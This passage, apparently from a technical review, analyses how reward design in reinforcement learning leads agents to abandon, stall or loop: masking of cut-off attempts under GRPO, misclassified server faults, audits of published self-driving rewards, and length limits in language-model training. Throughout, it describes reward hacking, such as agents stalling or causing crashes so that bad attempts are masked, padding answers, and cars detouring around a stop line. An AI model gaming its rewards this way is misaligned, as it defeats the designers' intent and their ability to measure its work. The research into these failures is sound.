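All the attempts in the example were at the same bug. Since GRPO's baseline covers only one prompt, masking under GRPO rewards the agent for abandoning attempts that are going worse than its usual finished attempts at that bug. It doesn't reward the agent for avoiding a bug just because it is hard. If every attempt at some bug has a 10% chance of success, M for that bug is 0.1 and a finished attempt has an expected reward of 0.1, so the agent gains nothing on average by abandoning it.

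The same arithmetic applies if the designer uses one baseline for the whole batch and the three tracks are replaced with three bugs that have success chances of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.1. The agent stops finishing the hardest bug, then the middle one, and solves 30% of the batch. Here it avoids hard prompts altogether, including one it would have solved 60% of the time.

A shared baseline does no such harm if every attempt enters the update. The same baseline is then subtracted from the reward for finishing and the reward for stalling on the same bug, so it cancels in the comparison between them. Masking prevents this because the baseline is then subtracted only from the rewards of finished attempts.

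An agent that gives up on hard prompts also loses practice. Pu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Explore More, Drift Less*, trained a model to carry out tasks in simulated everyday apps. When they removed the hardest tasks from training, it completed 73.5% of the standard test set, compared with 79.5% when those tasks were included. They ran each version once, so some of the gap may be chance.

A baseline can also change within an answer, rather than being one number per prompt. Zhou and colleagues use a value network, which predicts the final reward again after every token. If it learns only from finished answers, it compares each step with other finished answers that continue from the same point. On the lost track, a perfect network would predict 0.1 and the agent would earn 0.1 on average, so stalling would bring no gain. Zhou and colleagues note that their proof for whole answers is therefore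 not guaranteed to hold token by token. Cut-offs still became more common in their experiments, perhaps because real networks predict imperfectly and even a perfect one would give the agent no incentive to finish.

### The case for masking

The main argument for masking is that a cut-off attempt may have been sound. *DAPO* argues that penalizing such an attempt can give a model a misleading signal about whether its reasoning was valid. Nearly a quarter of the cut-off attempts that Song and colleagues examined had already fixed the bug, and scoring them zero would have discouraged every step that led to the fix.

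The argument for masking is strongest when the token limit is tight. *AceReason-Nemotron 1.1* (2025) compared masking cut-off answers with giving them a negative reward at several stages of training in mathematics. Masking worked better in the first stage, when the limit was about 8,000 tokens, and worse in the last, when it was about 32,000. This is probably because a short limit cuts off many answers that would have been correct, while most answers that exceed a long limit would have failed anyway.

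Masking also changes little while cut-offs are rare. Zhou and colleagues prove that, for a fixed baseline, masking shifts the expected update by at most twice the share of attempts cut off, times the largest contribution a single attempt can make. If 1% of attempts hit the limit, the shift is at most 2% of that largest contribution, but at 40% the bound rises to 80%, which guarantees very little. A low share at the start of training may not last, because masking can make cut-offs more common.

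Discarding unfinished episodes can also stall training. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes a run in which many good attempts were long and routinely hit the cap. Masking them left too few attempts per group to show any difference in reward, so the model stopped improving. Raising the cap so that the long attempts could finish fixed the problem.

Even poor attempts are useful for comparison. *Process Reward Informed Tree Rollout for Effective Multi-Turn RL* (2026) stops some attempts early based on a score for their progress so far. In one version of the method, keeping these attempts in the group instead of leaving them out raised the share of software bugs solved from 23.4% to 26.0%.

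*Breaking Training Bottlenecks* (2026) trains coding models and masks a cut-off answer only if it meets further conditions, such as containing no repetitive loops. This gave more stable training and better final performance than masking every cut-off answer or none. In the same experiments, answers grew towards the length limit faster as the share of masked answers increased. Under these conditions, a model can't get a cut-off answer masked by repeating itself, but it might still do so with varied padding.

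### Cut-offs the agent can cause and cut-offs it can't

Server crashes are different if they occur regardless of what the agent does, because the chance of finishing is then constant and the agent can raise its success rate only by raising M. In that case, it is correct to leave crashed attempts out of both the update and the baseline, although the same treatment did the most damage in the three-track example.

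Scoring server faults as failures can train an agent to prefer a worse method. Suppose each step carries a 0.5% risk of a fault, and the agent can choose between a 20-step method that succeeds 60% of the time when no fault occurs and a 100-step method that succeeds 80% of the time. The short method finishes without a fault in 90% of attempts and the long one in 61%. If faults score zero, the short method averages a reward of 0.54 and the long one 0.48, so training favors the short method. If faulted episodes are masked and left out of the baseline, the long method scores above average and training favors it.

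Counting a faulty episode as a zero in the baseline is also a mistake, even if that episode gets no update. *Maco-RL* (2026), on training agents across several kinds of task, warns that this would artificially inflate the advantages of the other episodes in the group. Pu and colleagues therefore remove faulty episodes before computing the group's statistics, and *MintAct* (2026), on agents that operate computer interfaces, excludes them from both the statistics and the update.

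Such faults can be frequent. *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* (2026) describes an audit of a coding agent's early training attempts. About 16% contained at least one failure caused by the sandbox, the isolated environment where the agent's code runs. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Tool-Using Agents* (2026) reports that deliberately making tool calls fail during training had little effect at low rates, but produced clearly worse agents when 10% of calls failed.

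The designer therefore has to record why each attempt ended. *Rufus-Air* (2026), a recipe for training language models, labels each ending by type so that the training software can distinguish an exhausted budget from a fault in execution. *Maco-RL* treats time-outs, step limits and full context windows (the maximum text a model can process at once) as budget cut-offs. For a family of tasks that rarely need long interaction, it scores these cut-offs zero and keeps them in both the baseline and the update, because they may result from repeated tool calls or invalid output.

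The label on an ending doesn't always reveal its cause. A time-out can come from an infinite loop the agent wrote or from an overloaded machine. In the KAT-Coder system, time-outs spoiled 6–7% of attempts while the disks were nearly full, and under 1% after engineers fixed the storage. Attempts discarded as malformed raise the same problem. *ClawGym II* (2026) discards attempts whose record splits into too many branches, on the grounds that they have usually fallen into repeated or failed generation. If an agent's own behavior can trigger the discard, the agent can keep a bad attempt out of training.

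Pu and colleagues score or discard an unfinished episode depending on what caused the failure. If the agent's code loops forever or uses up its own memory allowance, the episode scores zero, like any wrong answer. If a neighboring episode used up the memory, or the server process died on its own, they discard the episode. They rely on the server to classify the cause and acknowledge that this is a heuristic, because an agent that runs arbitrary code can cause every kind of failure that the infrastructure can.

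If the server mistakenly classifies its own fault as the agent's, a good attempt may score zero, which adds noise. If it mistakenly classifies a crash the agent caused as its own fault, the agent has found a way to get an episode masked, and training may make such crashes more common on attempts that are going badly. Pu and colleagues did not log how many episodes they removed at each step, so they can't report whether the number grew during training.

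## Published driving rewards checked by calculation

The incentives derived so far depend only on the returns of a few kinds of episode, so a designer can check a reward function for them by calculation, before training. Knox and colleagues did this for self-driving cars, where the simplest way to abstain is to stay parked, as people do when they refuse to drive in severe weather.

They gathered 19 publications, including every paper on reinforcement learning for driving that they could find at the leading robotics and machine-learning venues, plus some from venues that specialize in driving. They chose 10 for close study and describe the choice as arbitrary. Only one of the 10 specified its task in full, so they asked the other papers' authors for missing details such as time limits and discount factors. They left one of the 10 out of the calculation because collisions appear to be impossible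 in its task. The remaining nine date from 2017 to 2020, so the results describe academic research of that period.

### A certain crash against a parked car

For each reward function, Knox and colleagues estimated the return in three cases: the car stays parked, drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination, or arrives. They assumed a plausible speed, no avoidable penalties and no discounting. Where a paper gave too little information, they assumed a route of 1 km.

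| Task and year of the reward function | Crash halfway | Stay parked | Arrive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Town driving, CARLA simulator, 2017 | 501 | 0 | 1,003 |
| Crossing an intersection, 2018 | −10.1 | −1 | 0.8 |
| Racing video game, 2018 | 532,980 | 0 | 1,065,960 |
| Vision-based town driving, 2018 | 16,900 | 0 | 36,000 |
| Driving through a crowd (LeTS-Drive), 2019 | −2,342 | −120 | −31 |
| Roundabout, 2019 | 601.5 | −50 | 1,225 |
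| Highway, 2019 | 673.9 | 0 | 1,357.9 |
| Town driving with a motion planner, 2020 | 174.8 | −3,711 | 549.6 |
| Town driving along a computed path, 2020 | 599 | 25 | 1,200 |

Almost anyone would rather leave a car parked than send it to a certain crash. Seven of the nine reward functions give the crash the higher return, and only the intersection and LeTS-Drive functions rank staying parked above crashing. One of the seven comes from a racing game, which Knox and colleagues say should not be held to real-world safety standards.

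The seven functions fail mainly because they reward speed or distance at every step, and the rewards from half a trip exceed the penalty for a crash. The roundabout function gives about 5 points per tenth of a second at its best speed and deducts 10 for a collision, so about 0.2 seconds of driving at that speed offsets a crash. The CARLA function, as Knox and colleagues list it, gives 1 point per metre of progress but deducts only 0.00002 points for total collision damage and 2 points for swerving fully out of the lane.

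Comparing only the scores for how episodes end can be misleading. The 2020 reward function with a motion planner deducts the same 50 points for a collision as for running out of time, but it also penalizes the car at every step for driving below the desired speed. Over a six-minute limit, those penalties bring a parked car's return down to −3,711.

### From a chance of success to kilometres per collision

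Knox and colleagues calculated the break-even chance of arriving for the two functions that rank the parked car above the crash, treating the parked car as the unfinished episode. They then converted that chance into a distance, which is easier to compare with human driving.

Suppose arriving returns 10, staying parked 0 and crashing −90, on a trip of 2 km. The break-even chance is 90/100, or 0.9, which means nine arrivals for every crash. The nine completed trips cover 18 km and the trip that ends halfway adds 1 km, so the car drives 19 km per collision. In general,

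km per collision = (p/(1 − p) + 0.5) × length of the trip,

where p is the break-even chance. A car that goes further than this between crashes has a higher expected return from driving than from staying parked.

The intersection function has a break-even chance of success of 0.83 on a trip of about 20 metres, or one collision every 0.11 km. LeTS-Drive's is 0.96 on a trip of 40 metres, or one collision every 1.02 km. Because the trips are so short, even a required success rate of 96% permits a crash about every kilometre.

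For comparison, Knox and colleagues estimated how far a drunk American driver aged 16 or 17 travels between police-reported collisions by multiplying that age group's crash rate by 37 to account for alcohol. The LeTS-Drive function, the strictest of the nine, would still score driving above staying parked for a car that crashes 2,000 times as often as that driver. Seven of the nine score even a certain crash above staying parked, so they set no limit on how often the car may crash.

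The published calculation for LeTS-Drive gives a return of −515.71 for the crash, which mistakenly omits the part of the penalty that grows with speed. Including it gives the −2,342 in the table, and only this value produces the published break-even chance of 0.96. The published return would give 0.82, or 0.2 km per collision. The peer-reviewed version that Knox and colleagues published in 2023 repeats the error. *Closing the Planning-Learning Loop with Application to Autonomous Driving* (2021) uses the same collision penalty, 1,000 × (v² + 0.5) at speed v, which supports the corrected figure. The audit's conclusion is the same with either value.

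The human benchmark is rough, since simulators count every contact and the police never hear about many minor ones. Human crash rates also vary widely with the setting. *Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play* (Cornelisse, Pandya and colleagues, 2025) cites one police-reported crash per 800,000 km for the United States and one crash per 24,800 km for harder driving in San Francisco. Even the lower figure is about 24,000 times LeTS-Drive's 1.02 km, so all nine would still fail against a better benchmark.

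Extending the time limit to give the car longer to wait for a gap also makes the intersection function more tolerant of crashes. The function deducts 0.01 at every step, so a parked car loses 1 point over the 20-second limit used in the calculation. The same paper uses a 60-second limit when the car's view is blocked. If nothing else changed, the parked car would lose 3 points at that limit, the break-even chance would fall from 0.83 to 0.65, and the function would tolerate a crash every 50 metres.

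### Matching the risk that people accept

The coding agent in the earlier examples tended to give up on bugs it should have attempted. The driving rewards have the opposite fault, because they favor setting off when the car should stay parked. A designer who aimed only to prevent abstention would miss this fault. A better aim is a break-even chance that matches the risk people would accept.

Matching it can take a very large crash penalty. On the invented 2 km trip, a crash return of −90 makes driving better than abstaining only if the car averages more than 19 km per collision. Raising that threshold to 2,000 km would take a crash return of −9,995.

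A designer can also start from the risk people accept and work back to the scores. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) includes a procedure that ranks the possible outcomes, then scores each one by how likely the best outcome must be, in a gamble between the best and the worst, for the gamble to be equally good. If people would accept a trip only when the chance of arriving rather than crashing is at least 99.9%, the designer can score a crash 0, an arrival 1 and a parked car 0.999. *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions* (2026) describes a way to narrow down the weights in a reward function by asking people which outcomes they prefer.

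Nobody appears to have repeated the audit on a newer sample. *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a survey of driving rewards, found no other approach to validating them, but objected that the checks are hard to do by hand. For example, it describes manually verifying whether a reward function unintentionally encourages bad behavior as impractical in a domain as complex as driving. This criticism is fair for an open-ended search for loopholes, but weaker for the comparison of a crash with a parked car, which needs only two returns.

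The same arithmetic applies to later reward functions. *A Safety-Oriented Self-Learning Algorithm for Autonomous Driving* (2024) awards 1.5 points per unit of progress and deducts 5 for a collision. If the reward sums these terms and the unit is a metre, 3.3 metres of progress offset a collision. In *Efficient and Generalized end-to-end Autonomous Driving System with Latent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024), the basic reward deducts 200 for a collision and adds the car's speed in metres per second at every step, so 25 steps at 8 metres per second offset a collision. The version used in the experiments deducts a further 200 whenever the time to a possible collision is too short.

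That basic reward also deducts 0.1 at every step, which the paper says is meant to stop the car from standing still. A moving car loses the same 0.1, so the deduction only favors shorter episodes, including those that end in a crash.

Some published reward terms favour inaction. *A Comprehensive Review of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2025) lists a small bonus for every step without a collision, which a parked car would receive until the time limit.

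### The car that never moves

Knox and colleagues object to their own test on the grounds that, under a realistic crash penalty, an agent that drives badly early in training may correctly learn not to move and so miss the practice it needs, like the stalling model described earlier.

On the 2 km trip, arriving earns 10 and parking earns 0. Driving therefore has a higher expected reward than parking only if the crash penalty is below 10p/(1 − p), where p is now the car's actual chance of arriving. A beginner that arrives 20% of the time will keep driving only if the penalty is below 2.5. Under the penalty of 9,995, it averages about −7,994 by driving.

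Teams may have used lenient crash penalties to get around this problem. All eight teams that described their design process to Knox and colleagues had adjusted their rewards by trial and error until the car learned to drive satisfactorily. A team whose car stays still has an obvious reason to reduce the crash penalty.

Freezing doesn't require an extreme penalty either. Cornelisse and colleagues explain how it can happen with a reward of 1 for reaching the goal and −0.75 for each collision or departure from the road. A car that acts at random hits road edges far more often than it reaches its goal, so most advantages are negative and training makes actions such as accelerating less likely. They suggest either making the car's early actions random enough that it sometimes reaches the goal, or ending the episode at a collision without any penalty, so that the car loses only its chance of the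 goal reward. The second option puts the break-even chance at zero, which helps early in training but would fail the audit as a final reward. They offer both as practical advice and don't report a controlled comparison.

Knox and colleagues reply that a designer can begin with a policy that already drives reasonably well, or start with a small crash penalty and raise it to its true value as the car improves. Because the reduced penalty is temporary, the final reward still reflects the accepted risk of a crash. They argue that a permanently lenient penalty can't solve the problem, because the penalty needed to deter crashes without discouraging driving altogether depends on how well the car currently drives.

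The second reply works only if the penalty rises no faster than the car's skill. On the 2 km trip, the penalty could rise to 40 once the car arrives 80% of the time and to 90 once it arrives 90% of the time. It could reach 9,995 only once the car arrives about 99.9% of the time. If the car's skill levels off at 95%, raising the penalty above 190 makes the car stop driving. That would be the right outcome on public roads, though it would look like a failed training run. Knox and colleagues tested neither reply and list such an experiment as future work.

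Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026), in *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, vary the collision penalty across cars instead of over time. Each simulated car observes its own random collision weight between 0 and 1, so one network learns to drive under both lenient and strict penalties. They then test the network at the strictest setting. They vary the weights to fill the simulation with different kinds of drivers. The method might also prevent freezing, since the network gets practice under lenient weights, but they do not test this.

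### What the calculation can't predict

The calculation shows which of a few chosen drives a reward function favors, but not which policy a learner will find. Cornelisse and colleagues' reward has a break-even chance of arriving of only 0.43 if a collision prevents the car from arriving. A car that crashes once and still arrives, which their simulator allows, gets 0.25, more than a parked car. Yet in unseen traffic scenes their trained cars reached the goal 99.8% of the time and collided 0.44% of the time.

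This is possible because a clean arrival still scores 0.75 more than an arrival with a crash, so a car that can avoid crashing is rewarded for doing so. The break-even chance matters when the car can't make the trip safely and has to decide whether to set off. A car trained with a lenient reward can therefore drive carefully in ordinary traffic but still set off when it should refuse.

Sisask and colleagues modelled their reward on that of Gigaflow, an earlier driving system. Even at their strictest setting, the car loses only 2 points for a collision at 10 metres per second and can earn them back by reaching eight waypoints. Gigaflow's developers nevertheless reported more than 3 million simulated kilometres between incidents.

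Knox and colleagues' calculation can also miss a loophole. Sisask and colleagues penalized cars for crossing the stop line at a red light, but the line covered only the lane entering the intersection. Some cars learned to drive around it through the oncoming lane. The calculation would not have revealed this, because none of its three drives includes such a detour.

The returns used in training can also differ from the calculated ones. LeTS-Drive's parked car has a return of −120 in the audit, but the developers discarded every drive that reached the time limit, so the learner never received that return. Discounting has a similar effect. The 2018 vision-based function has a discount factor of 0.9 per tenth of a second, and the crash in the audit comes 30 seconds into the drive. Discounted to the start of the drive, the crash penalty is practically zero, while the speed rewards before it are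 worth about 600 points.

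## Experiments in simulated control tasks

Researchers study which policy a learner finds by training agents on tasks small enough that they can work out what a good policy looks like and compare it with the learned one. If the agent stands still, they can change one feature of the task or the learning method and see whether it starts to move. Most of the experiments below date from 2017 to 2020 and use algorithms that are now outdated. The newest experiment is from 2026 and is on the same small scale.

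### One grid, three policies

On the two-goal grid that Pardo and colleagues built, the agent that could see the remaining time correctly stayed put when neither goal was within its three steps. The agent that couldn't see it set off anyway, because of how it estimated future reward. Both agents used Q-learning, which keeps a table of how much each action is worth in each cell and updates it partly from the value of the next cell. Without a clock, the agent may be in any given cell with one, two or three steps left. In two of these cases the episode continues and the agent adds the next cell's value. In the third it ends and the agent adds nothing. For a cell that isn't next to a goal, the value therefore settles at

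value = −1 + (2/3) × 0.99 × (value of the best neighbouring cell).

A cell next to the 50-point prize is worth 49, after the 1-point penalty for the move. The formula then gives 31.3 for a cell two moves from the prize, 19.7 for three moves and 12.0 for four. An agent can't make four moves in three steps, but the table still values setting off at 12.0 and staying put at only 7.9, because the formula passes value from cells where there was enough time to cells where there wasn't.

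Pardo and colleagues note that methods that score complete episodes, without adding an estimate of the next state's value, don't have this leak. GRPO is one of these methods, so the leak would not cause a language model trained with it to start hopeless attempts.

They also trained a third agent, which couldn't see the time but used bootstrapping at the cut-off. It learned to head for the 50-point prize from anywhere on the grid. That is the best policy if the three-step limit exists only to make training convenient and the agent will later have all the time it needs. The rewards are the same for all three agents, so whether an agent in a distant cell should wait or walk depends on whether the limit is part of the task or only part of training.

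### Standing still for lack of a clock

An agent can also learn to do nothing because it can't observe the time. In the Last Moment problem, the agent should jump on the final step to avoid the trap's penalties, but if it can't see the time, it can only jump at an arbitrary step. In a ten-step episode, jumping at a random step averages −3.5 points, because the agent gains 1 for the jump and loses an average of 4.5 in the trap. Staying put for the whole episode earns 0, so the agent does better not to jump. The same reward produces a well-timed jump once the agent can see the time, so the reward alone doesn't explain the inaction.

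In the Queue of Cars, the exit is nine slots ahead. A car that always overtakes has an 8/9 chance of gaining each slot before it crashes, so it reaches the exit only 35% of the time, however long it has. A car that always stays in the queue never crashes but needs 18 moves on average. The best mix of overtaking and queuing therefore depends on the time left. The standard agent, which could not see how much time was left, settled on various inferior mixes depending on the random seed. It never had a reason to stall, since a time-out scores no better than a crash.

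The one-legged robot that stayed in place to collect its survival bonus is a more realistic case. It couldn't observe the time, and its future rewards weren't discounted. The bonus rewarded standing still, but that doesn't fully explain the behavior, because an agent that could observe the time learned to hop forward under the same reward. Just before the 300-step limit, that agent threw itself forward to gain a little extra distance.

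The likely reason is that the agent without a clock got contradictory feedback. Suppose a robot earns 1 point per step in a 1,000-step episode. Without a discount, the same pose is worth 990 points near the start and 10 near the end, and an agent that can't tell them apart learns an average of the two values. Pardo and colleagues plotted the estimated value for a pole-balancing task, and it stayed flat without a clock and declined correctly with one. A discount factor of 0.99 removes most of the conflict, since the pose is then worth between 87 and 100 points until the last 200 steps. This would explain why removing the discount so often broke learning in agents without a clock.

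### Matching the remedy to the limit

The first remedy is to add the remaining time to the agent's input as one extra number. Pardo and colleagues tried this on 19 standard control tasks and found that it made learning significantly better and more stable. It suits tasks with a real time limit. Some coding agents now get a similar count of their remaining steps.

Bootstrapping suits tasks in which the time limit is used only to make training easier. In one experiment, a ball had to push a cube to a target, which then moved elsewhere, so the task had no natural end. The agents trained in episodes of 50 steps, about enough to reach one target, and were then tested for 1,000 steps. The agent with bootstrapping reached far more targets than the standard agent.

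A second test shows how mishandling time-outs distorts learning from stored experience. An agent on a grid lost 1 point per step, had 200 steps to reach a goal and learned from a memory of past moves. If a time-out counts as a real ending, the penalties appear to stop there, so a cell where the agent once ran out of time looks better than it is. Time-outs become rarer as the agent improves, but a large memory still contains the old ones. When time-outs were treated as endings, learning got much worse as the memory grew. Bootstrapping at time-outs removed nearly all of that effect.

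Each remedy does harm when applied to the wrong kind of time limit. The robot that dives at step 300 will fall over if it has to keep going. Bootstrapping under a real deadline credits the agent with reward it will never receive. Bootstrapping also relies on the agent's own estimate of future reward, which may be wrong for situations the agent has rarely seen, so Pardo and colleagues recommend starting episodes from varied positions.

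### Effort penalties before the first success

In the continuous mountain-car task, an underpowered car must rock back and forth in a valley to gain enough speed to reach a flag on the hill. Farama Foundation's *Mountain Car Continuous* lists a reward of 100 for reaching the top and a penalty of 0.1 × a² per step, where a is the acceleration the agent chooses, between −1 and 1. The episode is cut off after 999 steps.

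A car that never moves scores 0. One that drives at full power for 100 steps and reaches the flag scores 90, and one that drives at full power until the step limit without reaching it scores −99.9. If every attempt ended in one of these last two ways, the car would need to reach the flag on about 53% of them for driving to have a higher expected return than standing still.

A competent agent reaches the flag every time, so its best policy is to drive. But an agent that has never reached the flag has received only the penalty for accelerating, so each reduction in acceleration raises its return. The Gym wiki's *MountainCarContinuous v0* warns that an agent that doesn't reach the target soon enough will learn not to move and never find it.

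*GEP-PG* (2018) measured how often this happens with DDPG, an algorithm that learns continuous actions such as throttle settings and explores by adding random noise. Over 1,000 trials of each version, DDPG reached the flag within 50,000 steps in 22% of trials with noise added to its actions, and in 42% with noise added to the network's parameters. A search method that ignored the reward and tried to produce varied behavior reached the flag after about 3,800 steps on average, sometimes during its opening phase, when its policies were essentially random.

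This is good evidence that finding the flag isn't hard in itself, but it doesn't fully isolate the effect of the effort penalty, because the two methods also explore differently. The search tries out whole policies, while DDPG perturbs the policy it is training. Running DDPG without the penalty would be a cleaner test.

The experiment also included a version of DDPG that started with the search method's experience, which gave it more varied examples to learn from. This helped slightly on the mountain car, though the search method alone still did better. DDPG also found the flag more often when its noise was strong at first and then reduced over time. Both remedies get the agent to its first success sooner without changing the reward.

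### When the end of an episode is worth nothing

Imitation learning trains an agent from an expert's demonstrations instead of a handwritten reward. In the adversarial version, a second network called the discriminator estimates the probability D that a given move came from the expert, and the agent gets more reward the higher D is. One common reward is −log(1 − D), which is never negative. The software implicitly assigns zero reward after an episode ends, so the agent in effect gets a bonus for every step it keeps going.

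Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues (2018), in *Discriminator-Actor-Critic*, demonstrate the problem with three places. The expert moves from the first to the second and then to the goal. Suppose the learner goes back to the first place once before finishing, so it makes four moves instead of two:

- The move from the first place to the second makes up half of both the expert's and the learner's moves. The discriminator can't tell them apart, D is 0.5 and the reward is about 0.30 (using base-10 logarithms).
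- The move to the goal makes up half of the expert's moves and a quarter of the learner's, so D is 2/3 and the reward is about 0.48.
- The expert never moves back, so D and the reward are both zero.

With a discount factor of 0.99, the expert's route returns 0.77 and the detour returns 1.06. The learner therefore does better by taking the detour, even though the discriminator correctly assigns the backward move a reward of zero.

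Jena, Agrawal and Sycara (2020), in *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions*, work out how strong this incentive can be. They consider a perfect discriminator that gives a reward of 1 for an expert move and 0 for any other, and a learner that copies the expert until the last move, then alternates between wrong and right moves forever. At a discount factor of 0.99, the loop's discounted return is about 50 times the reward for the final move it replaces. Looping yields more than finishing at any discount factor above about 0.62.

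The same bias can make a method look better than it is on tasks where the goal is to survive. Kostrikov and colleagues froze an untrained discriminator so that it output 0.5 for every input, which gave the one-legged hopper a constant reward per step. The hopper reached about a third of the expert's score without any demonstrations.

Kostrikov and colleagues tested two tasks that should end quickly: reaching for a block and pushing one block next to another. People demonstrated the tasks by controlling a simulated robot arm in virtual reality. Given 600 demonstrations, an agent with the always-positive reward failed completely because of the bias. Their remedy treats the end of an episode as a state the agent stays in forever, and has the discriminator learn the reward for being in that state. If the expert always finishes, finishing becomes valuable. With this change and the same demonstrations,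 the agent quickly learned both tasks.

Jena and colleagues then tested rewards on five small grids. In the first two, an episode ends only when the agent reaches the goal, while in the other three it can also end in failure. The table shows how often the trained agents succeeded, based on 20 test episodes from each of three training runs.

| Reward per move | Empty room | Locked door | Red door among four | Red door, then blue | Room with lava |
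|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always positive | 3% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Same negative amount for every move | 100% | 25% | 38% | 0% | 65% |
| Always negative, from the discriminator | 100% | 100% | 93% | 83% | 85% |
| Learned value for the ending | 100% | 83% | 26% | 70% | 76% |
| Positive or negative, from the discriminator | 100% | 100% | 97% | 91% | 97% |

With the always-positive reward, episodes ran to the time limit on every grid. The constant negative reward contains no information about the task, but the agent trained on it still solved the empty room, because reaching the goal was the only way to stop losing points. With four doors, any of which ends the episode, the agent went to the nearest one. That would be the red door a quarter of the time. Jena and colleagues give this success rate in their text, but their table has 38%.

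The learned value for the ending did poorly in the same room. Jena and colleagues explain that all endings share one value, so the wrong door gets as much credit for ending the episode as the right one. For the coding agent, this method would make both success and failure worth more than running out of time, without adding any difference between them. Their version of the method used a different learning algorithm from the original, which may explain part of the gap.

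The reward in the last row, log D − log(1 − D), is positive for moves that look like the expert's and negative for the rest. In the idealized loop, a wrong move loses 1 point before the next right move regains it, so looping returns about −0.5, while finishing returns 1. The argument assumes a perfect discriminator and an expert that doesn't loop. With only three training runs per method, this reward's small leads over the always-negative reward could be due to chance, but the collapse under the always-positive reward could not.

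### A penalty that helps only when stalling ends the episode

Panagopoulos, Perrusquía and Guo (2026), in *Dialogue Telemetry*, penalized unproductive behavior directly. They trained an agent to interview a simulated witness about a missing hiker. The agent could ask up to 25 questions to cover eight categories, such as the hiker's location, medical needs and clothing. Each question carried a small penalty, and completing all eight earned 10 points.

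The study's stalling index, from 0 to 1, rises when the agent keeps asking about the same category and gets similar answers with little new information. Stalling in this sense is narrower than letting an episode run out. One agent saw the index and estimates of how much it could still learn in each category, and it lost reward in proportion to the index. A second agent saw the same information but had no stall penalty. A baseline agent had neither the information nor the penalty.

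Panagopoulos and colleagues trained all three under two rules for ending an interview. Under the first, an interview ended only when the agent had completed every category or used up its questions. Under the second, it also ended as soon as the index reached 0.10, as though the witness had lost patience. The table gives averages at the end of training over 25 runs, with standard deviations in brackets.

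| Agent | Categories completed, stalling allowed | Categories completed, stalling ends the interview | Final stalling index under the two rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra information and stall penalty | 6.60 (2.62) | 7.16 (1.95) | 0.001 and 0.001 |
| Extra information, no stall penalty | 8.00 (0.00) | 2.44 (0.80) | 0.001 and 0.21 |
| Neither | 1.88 (3.13) | 3.24 (1.21) | 0.067 and 0.18 |

The first two rows differ only in the penalty. When stalling was allowed, the agent without the penalty completed all eight categories and stopped repeating itself, so it didn't need the penalty. Panagopoulos and colleagues think the penalty made the other agent too cautious while exploring. The large standard deviation suggests that the penalty badly harmed some runs while others did well.

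When stalling ended the interview, the agent without the stall penalty completed fewer than three categories, even though it could see the index. The deduction for each question may explain this, though the experiment doesn't test it. An agent that rarely completes all eight categories loses a little reward with every question, and repeating itself ends the interview and stops the losses. The final index of the agent without the penalty was 0.21, well above the cut-off of 0.10, which is consistent with this explanation. With the stall penalty, an agent lost more reward by ending the interview this way.

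A designer who copied the penalty from one setting to the other would therefore get the opposite effect, even with the same agent and questions. It is less certain how far the numbers apply elsewhere, because the witness drew on a small set of pre-written answers and the agent chose among 47 ready-made question types.

### What carries over from small tasks

Small tasks can show that a mechanism exists, but they are poor evidence of how often it matters, since the designers chose the prizes, penalties and limits. A single robot that stands still without a clock and hops with one shows that idleness need not come from the reward alone. But if the mountain car's effort penalty were a tenth as large, the success rate it needs in the example would fall from 53% to about 9%.

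Some of the results depend on the type of learner. The leak in the two-goal grid occurs only if the agent learns from its own estimates, and the mountain car stays motionless only if the agent has never succeeded. A language model usually starts reinforcement learning with some skill. The small coding model that Kim and colleagues started with, for instance, could already fix some bugs, so it would see successes from the start. But the advantage of looping over finishing comes from the rewards themselves, so it would exist for any learner that can find the loop.

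None of these tasks let the agent declare that it was giving up, so they provide no evidence on whether an agent would. They also make abstention unusually easy to judge. On a grid, an experimenter can count the moves to the nearest goal and know whether the agent was right to stay put. When a language model leaves a bug unfixed, the experimenter has to estimate whether the model could have fixed it, for example by running it many times on the same bug.

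## Experiments on language models with a length limit

Language models trained to solve mathematics problems write their reasoning first and their answer last, so an attempt that reaches the token limit usually has no answer to grade. Experimenters can estimate what the model could have done by raising the limit and testing it again. Since March 2025, several groups have compared scoring these attempts as failures during training with masking them.

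Most of the groups report results on AIME, an American school competition with 30 problems a year, each with a whole number as its answer. The model attempts every problem many times, and its score is the average percentage of correct answers. The score still varies by chance, and *AceReason-Nemotron 1.1* reports a standard deviation of 1.2 points with 32 attempts per problem and 0.7 points with 64. A one-point gap between two models is therefore weak evidence that one is better, and these figures don't include the variation between repeated training runs.

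### A flat penalty and a graded one

In *DAPO*, researchers at ByteDance trained Qwen2.5-32B, an open-weight model from Alibaba with 32 billion parameters. They suspected that their default of penalising every cut-off answer added noise, because it punished sound reasoning only for its length.

Masking the cut-off answers made training more stable and raised the AIME 2024 score from 30 to 36. Masking was the only change in that comparison, and the gain is well beyond the sampling error. The researchers kept the masking and added a change to clipping, which raised the score to 38, and then a graded length penalty, which raised it to 41. The penalty's 3-point gain was therefore measured on a system that already had the other two changes.

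Written as a formula, the graded penalty for an answer of L tokens is

- 0 if L is at most 16,384
- (16,384 − L)/4,096 if L is between 16,384 and 20,480
- −1 if L is above 20,480.

An answer of 17,408 tokens is 1,024 tokens into the penalty zone, so it loses 1,024/4,096, or 0.25 points. The system adds this penalty to a reward of +1 for a correct answer or −1 for a wrong one, which gives 0.75 or −1.25. Since a correct answer earns 2 points more than a wrong one, the 1,024 extra tokens increase the expected reward only if they raise the chance of being right by more than 12.5 percentage points.

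The graded penalty doesn't remove the sudden drop in reward at the limit. A correct answer of exactly 20,480 tokens scores 0, but if the model needs slightly more room and never states its result, it scores −2, assuming the grader counts the missing answer as wrong. A reward of +1 for finishing and −1 for hitting the limit would produce the same 2-point drop. The graded penalty helps by giving the model a reason to finish earlier, so fewer answers end near the limit.

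The graded penalty did not help in every system. *JustRL* (2025) reports an experiment that trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for more than 3,000 steps. With a graded penalty on the last 4,000 tokens, the model's AIME 2024 score levelled off at 50%, compared with 55% without it. The researchers suspect that the model settled on short answers before it had explored which approaches worked. Their model was about a twentieth the size of ByteDance's, so the two results don't directly contradict each other.

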